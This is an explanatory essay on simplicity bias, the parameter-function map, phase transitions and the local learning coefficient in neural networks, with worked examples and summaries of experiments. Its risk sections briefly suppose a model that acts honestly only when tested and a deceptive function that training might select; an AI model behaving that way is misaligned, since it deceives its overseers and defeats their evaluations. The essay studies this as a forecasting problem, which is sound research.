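# Functional simplicity and phase changes in deep neural networks, and their use in anticipating AI risks

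## Functions, parameters and sudden change

Researchers can describe a trained neural network by its parameters, which are the numbers stored inside it, or by its function, which is the output it gives for each input. Many different sets of parameters produce exactly the same function. Researchers who study *functional simplicity* try to determine how short or regular a description of the function can be, regardless of which parameters produce it. Researchers who study *phase changes* look at sudden shifts in some measured property of a network, either during training or as developers build larger models. Some people who work on AI safety hope that either kind of measurement could give warning of dangerous behaviour in an AI system, but much of the difficulty lies in deciding exactly what to measure.

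### Networks, weights and training

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through several layers of arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the *weights*, or parameters), adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum. A common rule is the rectifier (relu), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Language models process text in the same general way, using numbers to represent pieces of words, and large ones have billions of weights.

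Developers choose a *loss*, a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples, and train the network by adjusting its weights to reduce the loss. *Gradient descent* computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step. If we picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction per weight, training is a walk downhill that ends, if all goes well, near a *minimum*, the bottom of a valley.

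The loss covers only the training examples, and a large network can fit those in many ways that give different outputs on other inputs. *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) cites an earlier experiment in which networks memorised photographs with random labels, taking not much longer than with correct labels. Yet networks trained on correct labels usually *generalise*, meaning that they do well on new photographs, so something other than the fit to the training data must explain which solution training reaches.

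### One function, many weights

Valle Pérez and colleagues frame the problem with the *parameter-function map*, which sends each weight setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with those weights. The possible weight settings form a set Θ, and the functions that the network can express form a set F. SGD moves through Θ, but generalisation depends only on which function in F it reaches.

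A network with two weights shows how misleading a measurement in Θ can be about F. Let f(x) = w₂·relu(w₁·x). With weights (1, 1), the network computes relu(x). With weights (10, 0.1), the first weight multiplies the input by ten and the second divides the result by ten, so the network still computes relu(x). For a single training example with input 1 and target 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero at both settings.

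Two common yardsticks nevertheless put them fifty times apart. The squared norm, the sum of the squares of the weights, rests on the idea that small weights make for a simple network. It is 1² + 1² = 2 for the first setting and 10² + 0.1² = 100.01 for the other. Sharpness rests on the idea that a minimum is simple if one can nudge the weights a fair way without raising the loss much, since one could then write the weights down to only a few decimal places. The usual way to measure it is through the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, and often through the sum of its diagonal, the trace. Differentiating ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² twice puts w₂² and w₁² on the diagonal, so the trace is also 2 in one case and 100.01 in the other. (That it equals the squared norm is an accident of so small a network.)

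Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues proved the general version in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). Multiplying one layer of a relu network by any positive α and dividing the next by α leaves the function unchanged. So for every minimum with a non-zero Hessian, there are arbitrarily sharp minima that give the same function. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't help, because that region extends endlessly along the curve of equivalent weights (w₁w₂ = 1 in the two-weight case), which makes its volume infinite at every minimum. Dinh and colleagues accepted that, among the minima people find in practice, flatter ones tend to generalise better, but they disputed that flatness explains this.

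The same trick works on a realistic task. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) compares solutions from SGD and Adam, a popular variant of SGD, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. In the default coordinates, the SGD solution was flatter and generalised better, as is commonly expected. A change of coordinates could make the SGD solution much sharper than Adam's, or much flatter still, without affecting generalisation.

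One response is to build a better measure of sharpness. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) derives one from the entropy of the Hessian, and layer-by-layer rescaling leaves it unchanged. Non-linear changes of coordinates still alter it, though, and measures that are unchanged by rescaling can differ in how well they track generalisation. Another response is to consider all the weight settings that compute a given function, rather than a single setting. The smallest squared norm among them is a property of the function, at least for a fixed network design, and so is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function.

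A finished network's behaviour depends only on its function, but the weights affect how training reaches it. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling changes the gradient too, so the argument against sharpness would count equally against gradient descent. In the two-weight network, gradient descent is stable near a minimum only for step sizes below 2 divided by the largest curvature, which allows steps of up to 1 at (1, 1) but only about 0.02 at (10, 0.1). With a step size of 0.1, training can settle at (1, 1) but will move away from (10, 0.1), although the function is the same at both points.

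### Simplicity needs a language

The standard theoretical measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K(s) of a string s is the length of the shortest program that prints s and stops. Applying it to a network requires writing the network's function as a string. For example, Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Such a network has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and the list of its 128 outputs specifies its function. If the outputs alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, a one-line program can print the list. If they look like coin tosses, there is very probably no program much shorter than the list itself, because short programs are too few to print most lists. There are fewer than 2¹¹⁸ programs shorter than 118 bits, so they can print fewer than one in a thousand of the 2¹²⁸ possible lists.

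No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a billion bits and print that string. The string would then have a short program, which contradicts its high complexity. We can still find an upper bound on K by compressing the string and adding the length of the decompressor to the length of the compressed string.

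Program length also depends on the programming language. Any program in one language will run in another with an interpreter in front of it, so a string's complexities in the two languages differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. The constant is negligible for very long strings, but this bound is no help for a list of 128 answers, because the interpreter may well be longer than the list.

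Each practical measure of complexity detects only some kinds of regularity. Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression, detects repeated stretches, so the digits of π count as random even though a short program can print them. Other measures use the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, or the fraction of inputs at which a small change flips the output. Parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd, takes one line of code to compute, but flipping any single bit changes the answer, so parity has the highest possible complexity under a sensitivity measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several such measures correlate with one another, although they detect different regularities. They claimed no special status for Lempel-Ziv and left open which measure best captures the regularity of real-world problems.

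The choice of inputs matters just as much. relu(x) and plain x are equal for all positive numbers, so somebody who tests only positive numbers cannot tell which of the two a network computes. It is possible to test every combination of seven yes-or-no inputs but not every possible photograph, so for a larger network Valle Pérez and colleagues used the labels it gave to 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. Two networks that agree on such a sample count as the same function, even if they differ on other inputs. This is a serious limit for safety, because the inputs on which a dangerous model would act differently are likely to be rare or missing in the sample. Dinh and colleagues also note that preprocessing the inputs changes the slopes of the prediction function, so a measure based on slopes gives a value a thousand times larger for the same function when lengths are in metres than when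 they are in millimetres.

### Phase changes and phase transitions

The vocabulary of sudden change comes from physics. A *phase*, such as liquid water or steam, is a regime of stable overall behaviour. A *control parameter*, such as temperature, is a quantity whose change can move the system from one phase to another. An *order parameter*, such as density, is a measured quantity that indicates which phase the system is in. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises the textbook division of transitions into abrupt and continuous. In an abrupt, or first-order, transition, the order parameter jumps, as density does when water boils. In a continuous, or second-order, transition, it grows smoothly from zero, as magnetisation does when iron cools, and fluctuations become very large near the critical point.

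Even the two-weight network has a transition if its loss includes the penalty β(w₁² + w₂²), which developers often add to pull the weights towards zero. The penalty's strength β is the control parameter, and the slope of the fitted function, m = w₁w₂, is the order parameter. Among all weights with slope m, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal, and it is then 2βm. The best slope therefore minimises ½(m − 1)² + 2βm, which gives m = 1 − 2β when β is below ½ and m = 0 otherwise. The transition is continuous because the slope falls to zero without a jump as β rises to ½.

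Adding a third weight to the chain, f(x) = w₃·relu(w₂·relu(w₁·x)), changes the quantity to minimise to ½(m − 1)² + 3βm^(2/3). As β rises, the best slope falls from 1 to ½ and then jumps to 0 at β ≈ 0.198. The solution with a positive slope remains a local minimum up to β ≈ 0.236, and the zero solution is a local minimum at every positive β. So if a developer raises β slowly, training can stay in the positive-slope solution until β ≈ 0.236, and lowering β afterwards does not restore the slope. Physicists call this dependence on history *hysteresis*.

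*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) works out the general case for deep linear networks, which leave out the relu rule. With more than two hidden layers, the patterns linking inputs to outputs appear from strongest to weakest, each through a first-order transition. Training noise can in principle move a network over the barrier between two minima, but it rarely does. The paper's order parameters group together many different weight settings that compute the same function, much as the parameter-function map does.

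Something similar happens in a network that recognises handwritten digits. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units on the MNIST digit collection, then raised β in small increments, retraining each time. The error rose in five pronounced jumps, and at each jump the network lost (or, in the other direction, gained) the ability to recognise particular digits. The curves for three networks that started from quite different weights coincided exactly, which is decent evidence that the jumps depend on the problem and the network design rather than on one particular set of weights.

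Strictly, a "transition" in physics is a change that becomes perfectly sharp as the system grows without limit. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) explain why sharpness depends on size in *Phase Transitions in Attention*. The probability of a state with order parameter m is proportional to exp(−Λs(m)), where s(m) is the penalty on the state and Λ grows with the size of the system. If the penalties on two states differ by 0.01, the state with the lower penalty is about 2.7 times as likely when Λ is 100, and e¹⁰⁰ times as likely when Λ is 10,000. A small system therefore passes gradually from one state to the other. The two worked examples avoid this smoothing because they take the exact minimum, which amounts to an infinite Λ. A rapid change that stays smooth however large the system becomes is a *crossover*, and on an ordinary plot it can look just like a transition.

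Lavie and colleagues found all of these in one small problem. They studied one layer of attention, the component of a language model that moves information between positions in a text, and gave it the task of copying the previous symbol. Their control parameter was the number of training examples. With the standard form of attention, the theory predicts an abrupt jump to copying at around 300 examples. With a simplified linear form, the layer first goes through a continuous transition to averaging over the whole text, and copying then emerges through a crossover. They checked the predictions by sampling and by ordinary training.

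An observer could in principle see a continuous transition coming, because the free energy curve flattens and fluctuations in the order parameter grow beforehand. An abrupt transition may give no such warning, since the old state can remain stable right up to the switch.

Most uses of the term "phase transition" in machine learning are looser than this. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a claim of a phase transition needs more than a steep curve. It needs an order parameter, preferably something other than the accuracy being explained, and evidence that the change sharpens as width, data or compute grows. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, Watanabe (2024) sets out an exact correspondence between physics and learning, in which training data take the place of random interactions between particles, but cautions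 that the usual infinite-size limit may not exist for layered networks.

Time is also a problem, because an experimenter can hold temperature or β fixed while the system settles, but the number of training steps keeps increasing. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish two kinds of transition. They call sudden drops in the loss during training "dynamical transitions", and describe their formal status as elusive. Bayesian phase transitions are defined mathematically. In these, as the number of examples grows, most of the probability over weights, given the data, jumps from one region to another, typically from a simple solution with a high loss to a more complex one with a low loss. They measure complexity by the local learning coefficient, which reflects how much the weights can vary near a solution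 without raising the loss much. They conjecture that a Bayesian transition underlies each dynamical one, and their evidence comes from a toy model.

A *phase change* is, loosely, any sudden change in a measured property of a network during training or as scale increases. A *phase transition* is, strictly, a switch between two distinct kinds of solution under a theory that defines the phases. Many phase changes may turn out to be phase transitions, but a plot alone is not enough to establish that.

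### Two hopes about risk

The first hope is that simplicity can help predict which of several functions training will produce. An honest model and one that acts honestly only when tested might fit the training examples equally well, and a bias towards simple functions might then determine which one training produces. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that functions differ exponentially in the volume of weight space they occupy, and that this probably has a large effect on what SGD finds. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) connects the idea to alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Developers steer a model mostly by choosing its training data, which shape its internal structure, and that structure determines what it does on new inputs. Bayesian theory predicts that a simpler, less accurate solution is sometimes favoured over an accurate but complex one. If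 that carries over to real training, a model could learn a crude approximation to the intended behaviour instead of the behaviour itself.

The central question is which notion of simplicity matters. "Be honest" and "look honest" are both short in English, but the length of each phrase has no clear bearing on how much of weight space computes the behaviour it describes. *You Are What You Eat* also discusses the objections that alignment may not need this sort of structural understanding and that such understanding may be unattainable.

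The other hope is that transitions mark when a dangerous ability or disposition forms. Lavie and colleagues warn that if models acquire capabilities without prior signal, they may move from one risk class to another before anyone can prepare. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has argued more broadly that growth in quantity can bring changes in kind. If a real transition lies behind such a change, an order parameter tied to the mechanism might show it more clearly than a behavioural test. Researchers still dispute how many of the reported jumps are real and how many result from how the tests are scored. Abrupt transitions would worry a developer most, and they are the ones that may give no warning. The developer may then be able to date the change only afterwards, by checking copies of the weights saved during training, called checkpoints.

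## Random networks and Boolean functions: are simple functions more likely?

The claim that networks favour simple functions rests largely on evidence from networks small enough for researchers to list everything they compute. Valle Pérez and colleagues set the weights of such networks at random and counted how often each function appeared. Because they used no training data or gradient descent, any preference for simple functions must come from the design of the network.

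### Scoring a function

A *Boolean function* has yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. The main network had seven such inputs, so its function can be written as a string of 128 outputs, listed in order from input 0000000 to input 1111111. It had two hidden layers of 40 relu units, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers in total. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that this network can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions.

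To score a string, they used Lempel-Ziv complexity. The method cuts the string from left to right into words, where each word is the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier in the string. It's easiest to follow on a network with four inputs, which has 16 outputs. The regular string 0101010101010101 cuts into three words:

0 | 1 | 01010101010101

After the first two symbols, everything copies what came before, so the rest is a single word. The irregular string 0110100010111001 needs seven:

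0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0101 | 1100 | 1

The score is the number of words times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, which is 4 for 16 outputs and 7 for 128. The method averages the word counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, but in both examples the two counts are the same. The regular string therefore scores 12 and the irregular one 28. A string of all zeros or all ones gets the lowest score, here 4. The score ranks strings but is not the size of a compressed file, since a string of 16 symbols can score 28.

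The alternating string belongs to the function that returns the last input bit. The function that returns the first input bit gives eight zeros followed by eight ones, and also scores 12. In general, the score depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, even though the order isn't part of the function, but Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the effect is negligible for simple orderings.

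### Ten billion random networks

Some functions came up repeatedly in the largest sample, which contained 10¹⁰ random weight settings. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice would be less than one in a billion billion. Ranked from most to least common, the functions followed Zipf's law, under which probability is inversely proportional to rank. For this network, the law gives the function of rank r a probability of about 1/(88.7r), so the most common function accounts for about 1% of draws. The formula has no adjustable constants, and changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference.

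By extrapolating Zipf's law to all 2¹²⁸ functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of 10¹⁰ networks can't measure probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰, so they could observe a spread of only about eight orders of magnitude.

All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. An earlier theoretical result, which Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived for a wide class of input-output maps, predicts this, and the idea behind it is a code. Somebody who knows the network's design could in principle work out the probability of every function, then give short labels to likely functions and long labels to unlikely ones. A function with probability 1/1,024 would get a label of about 10 bits, and in general the label takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The label and a description of the design together make up a complete recipe for the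 function. So if the design is simple, K(f) cannot be much larger than log₂(1/P(f)), which rearranges to

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b).

Here K(f) is the estimated complexity, and the constants a and b depend on the network's design but not on the function. When a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the maximum probability a function can have.

The bound only rules out functions that are both complex and likely. A design that made every function equally likely would also satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't prove there is any bias, so the evidence for bias comes from the sampling.

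They also trained the small network on targets of different complexity. The error on unseen inputs rose with the complexity of the target, and on random targets the network did no better than guessing. The error also rose with Lempel-Ziv complexity among targets with equal numbers of zeros and ones, so having nearly all outputs the same is not the only reason simple targets were easier to learn.

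For larger networks, they turned the bias into a guarantee about error. Let P(U) be the probability that a network with random weights labels all m training examples correctly. If training picks among the perfectly fitting functions in proportion to their probability, then the expected error ε on new examples satisfies, except with a small probability δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

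Suppose there are 10,000 training examples with two possible labels. Coin tosses would match all the labels with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the formula gives a useless error limit of about 50%. If a random network matches them with probability only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit falls to about 7%. On a two-class version of MNIST with 10,000 training images, a convolutional network, which is designed for images, had an error of 2.3% against a limit of 13.4%. On CIFAR-10, the error was 32.0% and the limit was 48.5%. The limits are loose, but they rank the datasets correctly and rise, as they should, when the experimenters corrupt more of the labels.

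### Does training follow the same odds?

All this assumes that gradient descent has no strong bias of its own. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021), using the task of telling odd MNIST digits from even ones. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images until it made no errors on them, then recorded its answers on 100 test images. They treated those 100 answers as the function, so 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions fitted the training data. They repeated the training a million times from different random starting weights.

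Mingard and colleagues wanted a comparison with random weights that happen to fit the training data, but sampling weights until some labelled 10,000 images correctly would take far too long. They instead used a *Gaussian process*, which is what a network with random weights becomes as its layers grow infinitely wide. The outputs for any set of images then follow a joint bell-curve distribution, so they conditioned this distribution on the training labels and drew a million samples from it directly.

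The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under random sampling. For most of these functions, the two probabilities agreed to within a factor of ten. Under each method, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability. SGD did slightly worse here, with an average error of 1.88% compared with 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for other variants of SGD, and for data consisting of pictures of clothing and film reviews.

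Such agreement isn't automatic, since an idealised version of gradient descent, with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, missed functions that made up about a third of SGD's probability. Still, the experiment covers wide networks and only 100 test images, and SGD produces functions with many errors too rarely for anyone to compare their probabilities. In the earlier work on Boolean functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the correlation became significantly worse when they chose a different variance for the random weights. In his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) writes that SGD approximates random sampling in wide networks, but that the approximation breaks down when training substantially changes the network's internal representations, which researchers call *feature learning*.

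### One simple function against many complex ones

Even if every simple function is more likely than every complex one, a randomly drawn network may still be more likely to compute a complex function, because complex functions are far more numerous. Each extra bit of description doubles the number of possible descriptions, so there are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K.

If the bias has a = ½, a function of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^(−K/2). Any one function of complexity 20 is then 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely as any one of complexity 100. But there are 2⁸⁰ times as many functions of complexity 100, so a randomly drawn function is 2⁴⁰ times as likely to have complexity 100 as complexity 20.

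*Pointwise* simplicity bias compares individual functions, while *overall* simplicity bias concerns the complexity of the function that a draw produces. The bound on P(f) is pointwise. Multiplying the probability of each function of complexity K by the number of such functions gives the overall probability of that complexity, 2ᴷ × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K). If a is below 1, a draw is more likely to produce a complex function because there are so many more of them. If a is exactly 1, the two factors cancel and all complexities are equally likely.

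Zipf's law suggests a = 1, because it gives every doubling of rank the same share of probability. For the seven-input network, the functions ranked 1,001 to 2,000 together make up about 1/128 of all draws, and so do those ranked 1,000,001 to 2,000,000. If rank roughly follows complexity, no level of complexity dominates the draws.

One can also argue backwards from trained networks. If training tends to end at simple functions, and picks each function about as often as random sampling does, then random sampling among the functions that fit the data must also favour simple ones. The bias would then come from the network's design. But this argument depends on the assumption that trained networks do end at simple functions.

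The distinction matters for forecasting AI behaviour. Even if a particular honest function is simpler than a particular deceptive one, that alone is not enough to predict which kind of behaviour training will produce, because there may be vastly more functions of one kind than the other.

### Changing the strength of the bias

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured the overall distribution directly in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They also found a way to weaken the bias, which earlier experiments had lacked. In a network with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units, they replaced relu with tanh, a smooth rule that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and varied σ_w, which sets the spread of the random weights. When σ_w is small, the network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs tend to stay similar from layer to layer. When σ_w is large,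 the network is in a chaotic regime, where small differences grow and the output becomes erratic.

In 10⁸ draws at σ_w = 1, the distribution over complexity was nearly flat, as the calculation for a = 1 predicts. At σ_w = 8, it was heavily skewed towards complex functions. Yet Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions at σ_w = 8 were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. The chaotic network therefore has an enormous pointwise bias towards simplicity, even though a random draw from it is usually complex.

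The objection is correct. In the 2023 experiment, an ordinary relu network with random weights, which behaves almost exactly like the tanh network at σ_w = 1, does not usually compute a simple function. Its bias toward simplicity is just strong enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. No level of complexity starts with a large advantage, so the training data can determine how complex the learned function is.

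Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starting points, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the σ_w = 1 networks made far fewer errors than the σ_w = 8 networks. The function the σ_w = 1 networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets.

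They could predict much of this without training any networks. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, so one that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. For each level of complexity, they took the few most accurate functions, calculated this probability and multiplied it by the share of random draws at that level. The result matched the complexities of trained networks for three target functions and several training set sizes.

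That match is more persuasive than the difference in error alone. Changing σ_w also changes where gradient descent starts, so a chaotic network might do badly only because it is hard to train well. But the prediction works using only random draws and the data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger σ_w and more layers again led to worse generalisation and more complex random functions, but those networks were too large for the full calculation.

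The bias toward simple functions weakens in the chaotic regime but doesn't vanish in any network of the size tested. According to Mingard, it vanishes only in the limit of infinitely many layers, where all Boolean functions are equally likely in a chaotic tanh network. No method tried in the 2023 experiments made the bias much stronger than in ordinary networks. A stronger bias might not help, since complex functions would become hard to learn when the data require them.

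### How much of weight space generalises well?

The *volume hypothesis* is about generalisation directly, not complexity. It holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up much more space than those that do not. Gradient descent would then find good solutions mainly because they are easier to hit. Chiang and colleagues proposed it under this name in 2022. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which introduces the local volume measure, gives a related version in which simple functions take up the extra space.

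Tests of the volume hypothesis have given conflicting results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two of them. In 2024, Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted its training data perfectly, and found that the resulting networks generalised worse than networks trained with SGD. Another group used a method from molecular dynamics to estimate how densely solutions fill weight space at each level of test performance. In many cases, typical solutions generalised at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, because random guessing becomes infeasible with more, while the other group had used far larger training sets. Pakman and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the conflicting results.

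To test the range in between, they used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, so there were 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks. They estimated how many of these had each combination of training and test accuracy using the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy.

1. Start with the same estimated count for every combination of accuracies, and with a random network.
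2. Flip a few weights (between three and nine in these experiments) and measure the new accuracies.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g_old/g_new), where g_old and g_new are the estimated counts for the old and new accuracies.
4. Multiply the estimated count for the current accuracies by a factor greater than 1, which makes the search less likely to return there.
5. Once the search has visited all the combinations about equally often, shrink the factor and repeat.

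The search returns too often to common combinations unless their estimated counts are large, so by the end the estimates reflect how common each combination is. The longest run took 645 hours. Pakman and colleagues then found the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors and compared it with the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent. The table gives the advantage of full-batch gradient descent in percentage points. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing.

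| Data and network | 30 training images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The advantage shrank in every case between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600 it shrank in five of the six cases here, but with small-batch SGD it grew in three of six. Some of those changes are well within the variation between training runs. The advantage never disappeared. As the training set grew, the solutions' test accuracies also clustered more tightly.

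Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the network's design matters more as data accumulate. This sensibly reconciles the two earlier results, but it depends on measuring gradient descent's advantage in percentage points. On MNIST with the base network and 30 images, the error rate was 71.5% for random solutions and 41.3% for gradient descent, a ratio of about 1.7. With 600 images, the rates were 25.0% and 11.5%, a ratio of about 2.2. Measured as a ratio, gradient descent's advantage on MNIST grew for all three networks. On Fashion-MNIST, it shrank by either measure.

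In the 2021 comparison by Mingard and colleagues, random sampling did slightly better than SGD with 10,000 images, which fits the proposed trend. But that task had only two classes and the random sampling was for an infinitely wide network, so the result can't be added to the table as its next column. Pakman and colleagues also stress that weights of +1 and −1 differ from the weights in ordinary networks.

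Volume can also favour a worse solution. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compares networks trained on different amounts of MNIST. A network trained on all the data also fits a 1% sample of it, so it is a possible solution for that sample. Training on the sample alone never finds it, and the proposed explanation is that the solutions it does find fill a much larger volume. On this account, extra data help by ruling out the large regions of poorer solutions.

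Pakman and colleagues argue that simplicity is the more basic of the two ideas. The probability of each function under random weights is a fixed property of a network and its training data, but the space that good solutions occupy also depends on which new examples are used to test generalisation. If random weights give the correct function with probability p, guessing takes about 1/p attempts on average. This is roughly like choosing from a list of 1/p functions, so the number of examples needed to pick out a good one grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the correct function is simple, p is relatively large and a modest number of examples is enough.

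### Simplicity for which network?

The strength of the bias towards simple functions depends on the network's design. Drawing the weights from a wider distribution makes a tanh network chaotic but barely affects a relu network. The effect of depth also varies. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that going from no hidden layers to two made complex functions more common among random relu networks, probably because the network could express more functions. Adding further layers, up to eight, made simple functions more common again. In a chaotic tanh network, extra layers make the functions more complex.

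*Neural Redshift*, a 2024 paper by Teney and colleagues, supports the general point. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary, the great majority of an untrained network's possible weight settings compute functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low but depends on the network's design.

Network designs can also differ in which functions count as simple. Mingard studied a network with discrete weights in which each setting of the weights corresponds exactly to a logical formula made of AND-conditions joined by OR. The natural measure of a function's complexity for this network is the length of its shortest such formula. Functions with short formulas are exponentially more likely under random weights, and the network can learn them, but it cannot learn functions with long formulas. Weight decay, the penalty that pulls weights towards zero, strengthens this bias towards short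 formulas.

Parity can be computed by a short program, but it is a bad case for such a network. For seven bits, a formula of this type needs 64 separate conditions, one for each input with an odd number of ones. Mingard treats parity as a special case that generalises badly.

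## Measuring the simplicity of a solution by the volume around it

In a network with millions of weights, any particular function is far too rare to turn up when researchers draw weights at random, so the counting experiments on small networks don't carry over. Researchers can instead start from a finished network and measure how much its weights can move before the loss rises noticeably, an approach suggested by singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. A solution whose weights can move a lot takes little information to specify, and in that sense it is simple. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a number, the local learning coefficient (LLC), that researchers can estimate for large networks.

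### How fast the volume shrinks

Take weights w* at a local minimum of the loss and draw a small ball around them. (The loss here is the average over all the data the network could meet, not only the training examples.) For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1).

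The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears from the formula, and dividing the tolerance by 100 divides the volume by 100^λ. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so the solution is simple.

A few small losses show what λ measures:

- For a loss of u² in a single weight, u must lie within √ε of zero, so λ is ½. With d weights and a loss that curves upwards in every direction, the allowed region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2.
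- For (u + v)², only the sum of the two weights matters. The allowed region is a strip along the line u + v = 0, with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is ½ even though there are two weights.
- For u⁴, u can be as large as ε^(1/4), so λ is ¼. If ε is one in a million, u can move by about 0.03, compared with 0.001 for u².
- For u²v², the allowed region is a cross around the two axes. Its area within the square from −1 to 1 is 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ is ½ and m is 2.

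Statisticians call a model *regular* if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters has a first-order effect on those predictions. In a regular model, λ is d/2 everywhere, so it depends only on the number of parameters, d. Neural networks are *singular* because many changes to the weights leave the function unchanged, so λ can vary from one solution to another.

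The exponent also avoids the rescaling problem that Dinh and colleagues found in measures of sharpness. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₂·relu(w₁·x), the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² is zero along a curve, and the weights within the tolerance form a thin strip around it. The strip is about seven times narrower near (10, 0.1) than near (1, 1), but its width is proportional to √ε in both places, so λ is ½ at both. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Such a change multiplies the volumes near w* by factors between two fixed positive bounds, which can alter c but not the exponent. The argument applies only in the limit of very small ε, and at any fixed tolerance the volume still depends on the coordinates.

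### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near w*, favoring those with lower loss, and measure how far the loss rises on average.

Suppose the sampler visits each weight setting with probability proportional to exp(−k × excess loss), where the excess loss is the loss minus its value at w*. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the average excess loss is λ/k, so multiplying it by k gives λ. The average is d/(2k) with d quadratic directions and 1/(4k) with u⁴, consistent with the values above.

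The estimator uses k = n/log n, where n is the number of training examples and log is the natural logarithm. This choice comes from an earlier result by Watanabe.

1. Start the sampler at the trained weights w* and record their training loss.
2. Draw a small random batch of examples and compute the gradient of the loss on it.
3. Move the weights a small step downhill (multiplying the gradient by k), add a pull back towards w* of strength γ, and add random noise.
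4. Repeat thousands of times, recording the loss each time, and discard the early part of the run, before the loss has levelled off.
5. Subtract the loss at w* from the average of the recorded losses and multiply by n/log n.

With 50,000 examples, n/log n is about 4,620. If the average loss is 0.02 higher than at w*, the estimate is about 92.

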